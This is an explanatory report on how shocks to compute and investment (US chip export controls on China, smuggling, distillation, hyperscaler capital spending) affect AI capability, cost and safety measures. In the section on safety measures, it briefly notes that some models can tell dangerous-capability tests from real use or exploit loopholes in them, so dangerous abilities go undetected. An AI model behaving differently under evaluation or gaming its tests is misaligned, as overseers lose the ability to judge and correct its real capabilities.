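# How shocks to compute and investment affect AI capability, cost and safety, and how well forecasts capture the response

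## From money to chips to capability: the chain and its measures

Artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT run on compute, the arithmetic that specialised chips carry out in data centres. Developers need compute to train models, test ideas for new ones and respond to users. The compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). This growth requires chips, buildings, electricity and a great deal of money, any of which can arrive faster or slower than planned.

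Shocks to compute and investment have occurred repeatedly since 2022. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Technology companies sharply increased their spending on data centres, and investors twice became alarmed. In 2026 chips ran short, and leading developers also paused some of their training. For each shock, one can ask how much it changed the capability, price and safety of AI, and whether an equal shock in the opposite direction would have changed them as much. Many AI forecasts assume a path for compute, so their usefulness depends partly on the answers.

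### How a budget becomes a more capable model

The chain starts with capital spending, which is money companies spend on lasting assets, here mainly data centres and chips. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives some of the quantities. One Nvidia H100, then the leading training chip, cost about $30,000 and could perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so a dollar bought about 10<sup>18</sup> operations a year. Buyers who want thousands of chips pay more per chip because they also need cooling, power supply and fast links between the chips. There is also a lead time, the delay between deciding to spend and being able to use the resulting compute. A chip factory alone takes around two years to reach production.

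The company that owns a chip is often not the one that uses it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, own very little hardware and rent most of what they use from cloud providers (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that the computing power available to OpenAI roughly quadrupled each year, from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

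A developer then has to divide its compute between serving customers and R&D. Serving customers means running finished models, which is called inference. R&D compute consists of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and the compute used for experiments. By Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, OpenAI gave R&D the larger share in 2024 and split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. Safety work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, draws on the same compute.

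AI developers use most of their R&D compute for work other than the final training runs of the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on R&D compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models. Those runs made up 9.6 per cent of the total at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese firms whose stock-market filings made the comparison possible. The margins of error are wide, and the figures measure dollars rather than operations. Even so, a developer short of chips could evidently protect its next big training run by cutting experiments, and the harm would then appear a model or two later.

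Training runs can also shrink while a company's total spending on R&D compute grows, so the size of training runs alone can wrongly suggest a contraction. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, yet Epoch AI put OpenAI's R&D compute spending at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025.

R&D compute raises capability in two ways. It allows larger training runs, which tend to give better models. It also contributes to algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of two to six a year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. For example, a model trained with ten times the operations, using methods three times as efficient, has thirty times the effective compute.

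The source of algorithmic progress is unsettled. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* lists three candidates: theoretical insights that anyone can adopt quickly, ideas that only start to work on big enough hardware, and experiments that themselves use up compute. If most progress comes from theory, a laboratory that lost half its chips would keep finding better algorithms at nearly the old pace. If most comes from experiments, the laboratory would have less compute and also find better algorithms more slowly. The article leans towards compute as the driver. In chess engines and several other fields, better algorithms and better hardware have contributed about equally to progress, which would be an odd coincidence unless the hardware was driving the algorithms. This argument is speculative, as the article acknowledges.

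In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) make the stronger assumption that experiment compute is the only input that matters for algorithmic progress, so in their model halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of capability on their measure. Bengio and colleagues conclude that if investment fell sharply, capability gains would depend more on algorithms. That would help developers only if algorithmic progress continued despite the cut.

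Developers can also partly substitute compute used to run a model for compute used to train it. A model that spends longer on each answer can match a larger model that answers at once. In *GATE*, using ten to a hundred times more compute to run a model can replace about a tenfold increase in training compute, and this substitution can be repeated only a few times. A company that cannot train a bigger model can therefore run its existing one for longer on each question, but it pays for the extra compute every time.

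### Shocks, responses and two kinds of slowdown

A shock, in what follows, is an unexpected change in the supply of compute or in investment, measured against what was expected beforehand. Spending that doubles when everyone had planned for it to triple is a negative shock, however healthy it looks in the accounts. The response is the difference between what happened to some measure after the shock and what would have happened without it, traced over time. With $Y_h$ for the value of the measure $h$ months after the shock and $Y^0_h$ for the value it would otherwise have had:

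$$R(h) = Y_h - Y^0_h$$

Nobody observes $Y^0_h$, the outcome without the shock, so every estimate of a response depends on a guess at it. The guess usually comes from an old forecast, an extrapolated trend or a comparison with those the shock did not affect.

Researchers grade forecasts in two main ways. Directional accuracy is how often a forecast gets the sign of a change right, compared with chance or a constant guess. A proper scoring rule scores stated probabilities so that forecasters do best, on average, by stating the probability they believe.

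The simplest response to a shock is proportional, so doubling the shock doubles the effect, and a loss does as much harm as an equal gain does good. An asymmetric response may depend on the shock's sign, so that losing 50 units of something matters more, or less, than gaining 50. It may also depend on size, so that a shock of 100 has less than twice the effect of a shock of 50. A response can also be state-dependent, meaning that the same shock has different effects depending on conditions when it arrives, such as whether chip factories are already at full capacity. Economists often express the strength of a response as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a one per cent change in another. An elasticity estimated from gains need not hold for losses, and economists who study oil prices have developed statistical tests for the difference.

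Reports of an AI "slowdown" often confuse a change in level with a change in growth rate. Suppose a laboratory's compute quadruples every year. If it loses half its chips once and then resumes quadrupling, it stays six months behind its old path. If it loses no chips but its compute only doubles each year from then on, it falls further and further behind. After one year it has half the compute it would have had, and after three years it has an eighth. It takes six years to reach the level it would have reached in three.

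The amount of compute added in new AI chips, for example, has kept setting records while its growth has slowed a great deal. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI finds that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI sees signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

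### Measures of capability, cost and safety

Capability has no natural unit. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks (standardised sets of questions or tasks) into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It set the scale arbitrarily by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In theory, ten points represent the same advance anywhere on the scale. The index has the same faults as its benchmarks. Developers can tune a model to popular tests, and a specialised model can score low despite excelling at its speciality. Epoch AI also re-estimates all the scores together as new results come in, so a model's score from before a shock can change slightly long afterwards.

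METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own, instead measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent. Hours are easier to picture than index points, but the tasks are mostly well-specified software work. Bengio and colleagues point out that the tasks omit difficulties of real projects, such as incomplete information or limited resources, so the measure may overstate progress.

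The choice between these two measures can change how serious a shock looks. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If a model scores five points below expectation, the same shortfall can be described as a quarter of the ECI gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, or as a model that can handle tasks only about half as long as expected. Both measures need a model to test, so neither shows the effect of a loss of chips until the next model appears.

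Scarcity shows up first in the chip rental price, which is the market price of using one AI chip for one hour. Denain and Wu assumed $1.50 to $3.00 for the chips in their study. But an hour on one chip is a poor guide to what a customer gets, because newer chips do more per hour and better software gets more out of old and new chips alike. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

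The price at fixed capability is closer to what customers pay. It is the lowest price at which anyone can use a model of a stated benchmark level. According to Epoch AI, it has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. A decline that steep can hide a shock. If rental prices jumped by 50 per cent and providers passed on the whole increase, the ordinary decline would cancel the rise in a little over two months, even at the slow end of that range. A comparison of prices a year apart would not show it.

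Price per completed task is what a user pays for a finished piece of work, including failed attempts. It can rise even as the price of each word falls, because newer models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. This is probably the figure that matters to a business deciding whether to use AI. It is also the hardest to collect, because it depends on the task and on who judges whether the work is finished.

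Safety has the weakest measures. One usable measure is the capability lag, the number of months one group of models takes to match another group's earlier level. It matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the safeguards a company applies to its own service do not cover people running their own copies. Epoch AI reported that, on its version of the ECI for cyber skills, the best open-weight model in October 2026 matched the level of closed models six to seven months earlier. In 2025, Epoch AI found that open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. The true gap may be wider, because open-weight developers seem to tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively.

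The lag measures how long ago the leading developers passed the level the followers have now reached, so it does not show whether the leaders have since stopped improving. If a shock halted the leaders while the followers kept their pace, the lag would stay at six months until the followers caught up.

Dangerous-capability thresholds are levels of ability, for instance at helping a novice make a biological weapon, at which a developer has promised extra safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The date on which a model crosses a threshold is a natural thing to track after a change in compute, but a threshold doesn't show how far above or below it a model is. The tests are also becoming less reliable because some models can now distinguish them from real use or exploit loopholes in them, so a dangerous ability can go undetected.

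The remaining measure is the share of compute that a developer gives to safety work. It matters when chips run short, because safety and product teams then compete for the same machines. Companies rarely disclose how they allocate compute, and the share can mislead because 5 per cent of a fleet that has quadrupled is twice as much compute as 10 per cent of the original fleet.

### Why a loss and a gain may differ

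Some features of the chain limit the damage when investment falls. Chips already installed keep working when a budget shrinks. A developer that rents chips can lose them to a richer tenant, but they stay in use elsewhere. Trained models and algorithms also outlast the funding that produced them. A trained model is non-rival, meaning that developers can copy it any number of times without training it again. In *GATE*, better software raises the output of every chip in service, old ones included, so a company with no money for hardware still benefits, whereas better chip designs help only those who can afford new chips. Laboratories with little compute also work hard to use it efficiently. Epoch AI notes that this is how DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute.

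All of this suggests that losses should hurt less than equal gains help, but limits on chip supply suggest the opposite. An AI chip needs an advanced processor, stacks of high-bandwidth memory and special packaging to join them. Epoch AI estimates that four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90 per cent of the world's supply of that memory and packaging in 2025, and says packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. A buyer at that time could have spent half as much and got half the chips, but could not have got twice as many by spending twice as much.

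The limit can be gradual rather than a hard ceiling. In *GATE*, the cost of rapidly adding compute rises more than proportionally with the amount added. If cost rose with the square of the number of chips bought, a 50 per cent larger budget would buy about 22 per cent more chips, and a 50 per cent smaller budget would buy about 29 per cent fewer.

A hypothetical firm shows how these forces combine. It owns 100 units of chips, retires 10 a year and normally buys 100 at a price of 1 each, so it would normally end the year with 190. This year its suppliers can deliver at most 120 units, so spending more than 120 only raises the price.

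| Budget | Units delivered | Price per unit | Stock at year's end | Against plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (normal) | 100 | 1.00 | 190 | 0 |
| 50 (halved) | 50 | 1.00 | 140 | −50 |
| 150 (up by half) | 120 | 1.25 | 210 | +20 |
| 200 (doubled) | 120 | 1.67 | 210 | +20 |

Cutting the firm's budget by 50 leaves it 50 units of chips short, but raising the budget by 50 adds only 20 units, so the response is asymmetric by sign. Another increase of 50 raises the price without adding any chips, so the response also depends on the size of the shock. It is state-dependent too, because if suppliers had been able to deliver 150 units, a budget change of 50 in either direction would have changed the firm's purchases by 50 units.

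The stock of chips grew in every row. Even with its budget halved, the firm finished the year with 40 per cent more chips than it started with, so an outsider comparing only the start and end of the year would have reported healthy growth.

How long the shortfall lasts depends on how the firm retires chips. Suppose its budget returns to normal the next year. If it retires exactly 10 units every year, the shortfall stays at 50. If it retires a fixed share of its stock, the shortfall shrinks, because some of the chips it failed to buy would have been retired too. At the rate of about 30 per cent a year that Epoch AI uses in *GATE*, the shortfall falls to 35 units after one year and about 25 after two.

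## United States chip controls on China, 2022 to 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted which AI chips companies may sell to China. Chinese developers lost access to compute they would otherwise have bought, while American developers kept their access. Few compute shocks leave such a large group of developers unaffected, so comparing the two groups is a natural way to look for the effects of the controls. The comparison is rough because the groups also differ in other ways, including money and talent.

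### The rules and the chips that reached China

The Commerce Department first imposed general restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which stayed within the limits because they exchanged data with other chips more slowly. Commerce tightened the rule in October 2023 to cover these chips, and Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20.

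The controls acted partly as a steep price rise, even on the chips they allowed. Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's launch in 2024 and April 2025. Together these had only about as much computing power as 220,000 H100s, so buyers paid more than $80,000 per H100-equivalent when an actual H100 cost about $30,000. The H20 runs trained models better than this comparison implies, because it has fast memory.

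In April 2025 Commerce also began to require a licence for the H20. Washington lifted that restriction in July, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in its mid-2025 quarter.

President Donald Trump announced a larger relaxation of the controls in December 2025, saying that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has the same peak computing power as the H100. The Federal Register published the rule on 15 January 2026, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Officials would judge applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, and the chips had to pass independent tests in the United States and faced a 25 per cent tariff when they passed through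 the country.

The first H200s reached China only in August 2026, under Chinese import licences. Each buyer had to keep most of its American-approved allowance outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. By then, several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were held in Hong Kong until Beijing allowed them into the mainland, according to a Reuters report in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

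### How large the loss was

Most of the relevant quantities can be compared in H100 equivalents. The figure for China's total compute is derived from Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of it.

| Compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| All of China, end of 2025 | about 2 million |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | about 1.7 million |
| Chips smuggled into China by end of 2025 | 660,000 |
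| H200s held in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Huawei's output, 2026 | 880,000 |
| Nvidia's output, 2026 | 23 million |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre, August 2026 | 81,000 |
| World's largest AI data centre, August 2024 | 80,000 |

At the end of 2025, all of China had only slightly more AI compute than OpenAI alone. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports, based on customs records, that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

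Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates the gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its capacity from satellite images of buildings and cooling equipment. In August 2026 it had as much capacity as the world's largest AI data centre had two years earlier. But the largest data centre's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Horinger now has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which would be much slower growth than the largest data centres have had.

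Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that the compute gap between US and Chinese laboratories was about tenfold. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent more than Anthropic.

The export controls caused only part of the tenfold shortfall that Chinese laboratories face, and the size of that part is unknown. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. MiniMax and Zhipu, which are small compared with Alibaba or ByteDance, would have bought far fewer chips than Anthropic even in a completely open market.

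### A lag of seven months

Every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that, up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed US models by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

To compute the lag on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last date on which the leading American model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point as equal and averages the lag over all days. The daily lag grows by one day each day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it drops. It reached its maximum of 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

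The same rule gives a similar lag for 2026. The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's later edition of the index. The first American model to clearly pass that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025, about five months earlier.

The gap in points can widen even if the lag in months stays the same. If the leaders gain eight points a year, a follower seven months behind them trails by slightly under five points. If the leaders speed up to 15 points a year, the same lag leaves the follower almost nine points behind. If five points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon, the follower's models can handle tasks about half as long as the leaders' models can in the first case, and less than a third as long in the second.

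The gap in points can also change quickly. In late July 2025, the newest version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3, about two points below xAI's Grok 4. By December, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154.0 and no Chinese model had passed the 146.8 scored by OpenAI's o3, so the gap exceeded seven points. Each score has a margin of error of a few points, which could account for the July gap but not the December one.

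### How Chinese developers made up for missing chips

Chinese laboratories have had several sources of help, but each reduces their lag only if it helps them more than it helps their richer rivals. If both sides gain equally from a technique, a tenfold gap between them remains tenfold.

**Stockpiles.** Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, stockpiled foreign parts in 2024 and 2025. Its main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI estimates that leftover Samsung memory and memory smuggled in during 2025 were enough for about 430,000 more of these chips in 2026. That is over a quarter of Huawei's output for the year, and Epoch AI expects the stock to run out before the year ends. Stockpiling helped only Chinese firms, because only firms facing a ban need it, and it only delayed their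 loss of foreign parts.

**Smuggling.** Epoch AI estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure combines two estimates. One started from indictments and press investigations of chips that had left legitimate supply, including $2.5 billion worth that employees of the server maker Supermicro allegedly diverted. The other started from the number of dealers inside China and how much each sold. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling becomes known. Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter.

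Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling also seems to rise when the rules tighten. The *Financial Times* reported more than $1 billion of it in the few months of 2025 when the H20 needed a licence. Stricter rules therefore remove less compute than their terms imply. Smuggling benefits only barred buyers, who may pay one and a half to two times the normal price.

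**Rented chips abroad.** The October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not expressly mention renting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies appeared free to rent time on chips elsewhere, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips.

The US restricted such rentals in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that will give Chinese-owned companies access to more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing power, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Commerce Department says these rentals had been illegal since 2023. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China",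 as The Indian Express's *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reported.

Rental probably gave Chinese laboratories much more computing power than the licensed H200 sales did. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Renting abroad restored some of the access Chinese laboratories would have had without the controls, at market prices, which rose during 2026. It gave them no advantage over American laboratories, which also rent most of their chips.

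**Domestic chips.** Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 amount to less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output, adjusted for performance. Its best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI finds that high-bandwidth memory is the main constraint on Huawei's output. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Half of its 2026 chips use slower memory and are suited to one stage of running a model, processing the user's prompt.

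Chinese chips also have weaker software. Epoch AI describes their programming tools as buggy and badly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least a few years. Some Chinese companies say they already train models on domestic chips. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. Domestic chips mainly help laboratories that cannot buy Nvidia's.

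Ideas spread between laboratories through publications, gossip and people changing jobs. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), several other laboratories released their own within months, sometimes using several times less training compute. But even a laboratory that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the leader keeps improving its models in the meantime.

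American laboratories can also copy from DeepSeek's publications as easily as DeepSeek can copy from theirs. MiniMax and Zhipu would probably not spend so much on experiments if they could simply copy the answers. Epoch AI doubts that copying gives laboratories with little compute nearly enough of an advantage to make up for a tenfold gap.

It casts even more doubt on homegrown ideas. A shortage of compute pushes laboratories to try risky designs that need less of it, but testing those designs also takes compute. Some of the best ideas, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, also save more compute in larger training runs.

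**Training on rivals' outputs.** A laboratory can put large numbers of questions to a stronger model and train its own on the answers, which is often called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Distillation doesn't need much text. About four billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) are enough to transfer DeepSeek-R1's abilities to other models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

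Training on a stronger model's outputs favours laboratories with little compute more clearly than anything else discussed here, because the leaders have no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI infers from patchy evidence that it reduces the compute needed by several times, though probably not tenfold. Smaller models also learn less from this training. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's outputs, one with 32 billion parameters scored 62 per cent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and one with 1.5 billion scored 34 per cent, compared with 71.5 per cent for R1 itself. Models trained this way may also do better on popular benchmarks than on other tasks.

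Rough arithmetic shows how a tenfold shortage of compute could lead to a lag of around seven months. OpenAI's compute has quadrupled each year, so a laboratory with a tenth as much has what OpenAI had 20 months earlier. If both use equally good algorithms, and these become three times as efficient each year, OpenAI's effective compute grows twelvefold a year and the other laboratory is only 11 months behind. If training on OpenAI's outputs also cuts the compute that laboratory needs by a factor of three, the lag falls to about six months. All of these inputs are uncertain, so the near match with seven months is partly luck, but the calculation shows that a severe shortage of chips is compatible with a modest lag.

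### Whether the controls worked

The ECI data start in January 2023, three months after the first rule, so they don't cover any period before the controls. This rules out the usual way to estimate what Chinese developers would have built without the controls, which is to compare the two groups before and after.

The American laboratories aren't a clean comparison group either, because when chips are scarce, the ones that China cannot buy go to someone else. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November 2026 that the company's backlog of orders was so large that the rental rule would not reduce its total revenue. If she is right, controls imposed during a shortage help American developers as well as hurt Chinese ones, and the lag reflects both effects. In a glutted market, the same rule would reduce Nvidia's sales without helping American laboratories.

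The argument that the controls worked rests mainly on evidence about chips. Huawei cannot get enough memory. Chinese buyers pay well over the normal price for smuggled chips, which they would not do if domestic ones were good enough. The Indian Express reported that a recent study found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest their developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may actually be widening. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that even if Huawei's output grew a hundredfold by 2027, it would still be less than half of Nvidia's.

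The opposite case rests on China's AI models. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) at the research firm Rhodium Group, rates the United States and its allies as dominant in semiconductors but China as their equal in AI models. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links China's circumstances to its compute-efficient open-weight models and its growing use of domestic chips. In early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 scored 139 on the Epoch Capabilities Index with an estimated 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations of training compute, while xAI's Grok 3 used almost 90 times as much to score about the same.

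That comparison makes R1 look more efficient than it was, because reasoning methods were new and gave an unusually large boost, and Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 was inefficient for its size. The comparison also doesn't show that the shortage caused DeepSeek's efficiency, since DeepSeek might have found the same methods with more chips, and perhaps sooner. Nobody has shown that Chinese laboratories improved their algorithms faster than they would have without the shortage.

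The two cases are compatible, since one is mostly about inputs and the other about outputs. The evidence on chips is the stronger of the two, and the controls clearly deprived Chinese developers of a lot of compute. Their effect on capability was probably much smaller. On the rough arithmetic above, doubling Chinese laboratories' compute would move them about three months closer to the frontier, so if the controls halved that compute, they account for roughly three months of the lag. That estimate assumes that compute does not affect how fast the laboratories find or copy better algorithms. If it does, the controls set them back further, and more of the setback comes later.

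### Whether loosening reverses it

China has so far received few H200 chips. CFR estimated that three million of them in 2026 would have given China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. That many chips would provide one and a half times all the AI computing power the country had at the end of 2025. The first deliveries came seven months after the American rule, and they halted after a few shipments of about 10,000 chips.

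The Chinese government was much of the obstacle to H200 sales. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told reporters that China had largely refused to accept H200s even before Nvidia stopped shipping them. Chinese companies wanted chips, but their government wanted to reduce its dependence on American technology. Tighter US controls had strengthened that motive and given Chinese chipmakers a market. Epoch AI found that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power, at least on paper, after H20s stopped arriving. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong had about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's output for 2026.

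Chip supply therefore seems easier to cut than to restore. A seller's government can cut supply by itself, but restoring it also requires the cooperation of the buyer's government, and the restriction may have changed what that government wants. However, the opening was a weaker shock than the restriction. It was partial, conditional and short, it covered an ageing chip, and buyers had good reason to expect another reversal. A full and credible opening might have had a different result.

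The response of capability could be asymmetric in another way, because methods that DeepSeek and others developed under scarcity would still work if chips became plentiful. Chinese laboratories would then have both the chips and the more efficient methods, and could end up closer to the frontier than if the United States had never imposed controls. How much closer would depend on how much the shortage actually improved efficiency.

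### Open-weight models and safety

Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so China's lag is also roughly the delay before a given level of capability becomes available without safeguards. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight ECI points from January to May 2026. Its earlier figure, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

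The four-month estimate uses a lenient test for catching up. Epoch AI reruns the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 per cent of those runs. If the open model must score higher outright, the average lag is six months. The true lag may be longer still, because open models are tuned more heavily to benchmarks and closed laboratories sometimes hold back their strongest models.

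The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber skills, where the worry about misuse is most immediate. Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months is at the upper end of that range.

If chip controls account for three months of the lag, they give governments and companies about three more months to fix the weaknesses a new model can exploit before everyone has access to a model that can do the same. But the controls may also reduce safety by encouraging laboratories to release open models. A laboratory that has too few chips to serve many customers gives up less by publishing its weights, and Hugging Face lists the recent boom in open models as a possible effect of China's changing compute supply. This effect is hard to separate from imitation and strategy. Baidu cited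 DeepSeek's example when it switched to open models, and Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed ones.

Closed laboratories can lengthen the lag by offering their strongest models only to selected customers, because followers cannot train on outputs they never see. This would work against any follower, Chinese or not, and does not require chip restrictions.

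## The rise in AI capital spending since 2023

While export controls kept compute from Chinese developers, American technology companies began to spend far more on it than analysts expected. Most of the money comes from the hyperscalers, the companies that run the world's largest networks of data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. This increase in investment is large enough that one might expect to see its effects in the models.

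### How much the companies have spent

The yearly totals below come from *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart by the American investment company Vanguard. The growth rates are calculated from these totals.

| Year | Capital spending ($ billion) | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 159 | +21% |
| 2023 | 154 | −3% |
| 2024 | 241 | +56% |
| 2025 | 416 | +73% |
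| 2026 (year unfinished) | 777 | +87% |
| 2027 (analysts' forecast) | about 1,100 | about +42% |

Total spending fell slightly in 2023, while additions of AI computing power grew about sixfold. The companies probably paid for that first wave of chips partly by buying less of other things, so their total budgets did not reliably reflect AI investment until about 2024.

Published totals for capital spending in 2025 vary. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) cites Bloomberg's count of $359 billion for Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, while Fortune's *Big tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (2026) gives about $410 billion for the same four. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* adds Oracle and gets nearly $500 billion. Some companies include finance leases, long rental contracts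 that accountants treat much like purchases, and others don't. Epoch AI used regulatory filings to count cash spending and new finance leases for all five companies. On that measure, spending has grown 70 per cent a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

In January 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expected capital spending of at least $640 billion that year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of their results. By October they expected $720 billion to $740 billion: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135 billion to $145 billion at Meta. Some of this spending has little to do with AI. Amazon also runs an online shop, and its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter.

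Alphabet's capital spending and plans have exceeded expectations. Its *2024 annual report* (2025) projected spending of about $75 billion for 2025, but the company spent $91.4 billion, according to Rivkin's *Alphabet Inc (GOOG:NASDAQ)*, a note for investors. Analysts expected it to spend $119.5 billion in 2026. In February, Alphabet announced plans to spend up to $185 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Plans Record Spending in Race to Win AI Customers* (2026). The midpoint of its current spending range is two-thirds above the analysts' forecast.

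The year 2026 brought a large positive shock relative to analysts' forecasts, but hardly any relative to the trend. Growth of 70 per cent a year already pointed to $770 billion for the five companies in 2026, and the four other than Oracle plan to spend close to that between them. Anyone measuring the response to the boom has to choose a baseline first, because the choice determines whether there was a shock.

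Plans for 2027 are vaguer. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion. Bank of America estimates $1,163 billion for the hyperscalers, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). According to Vanguard's figures, analysts expect spending to level off after that at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. That forecast deserves little confidence, given how badly analysts misjudged Alphabet's 2026 budget.

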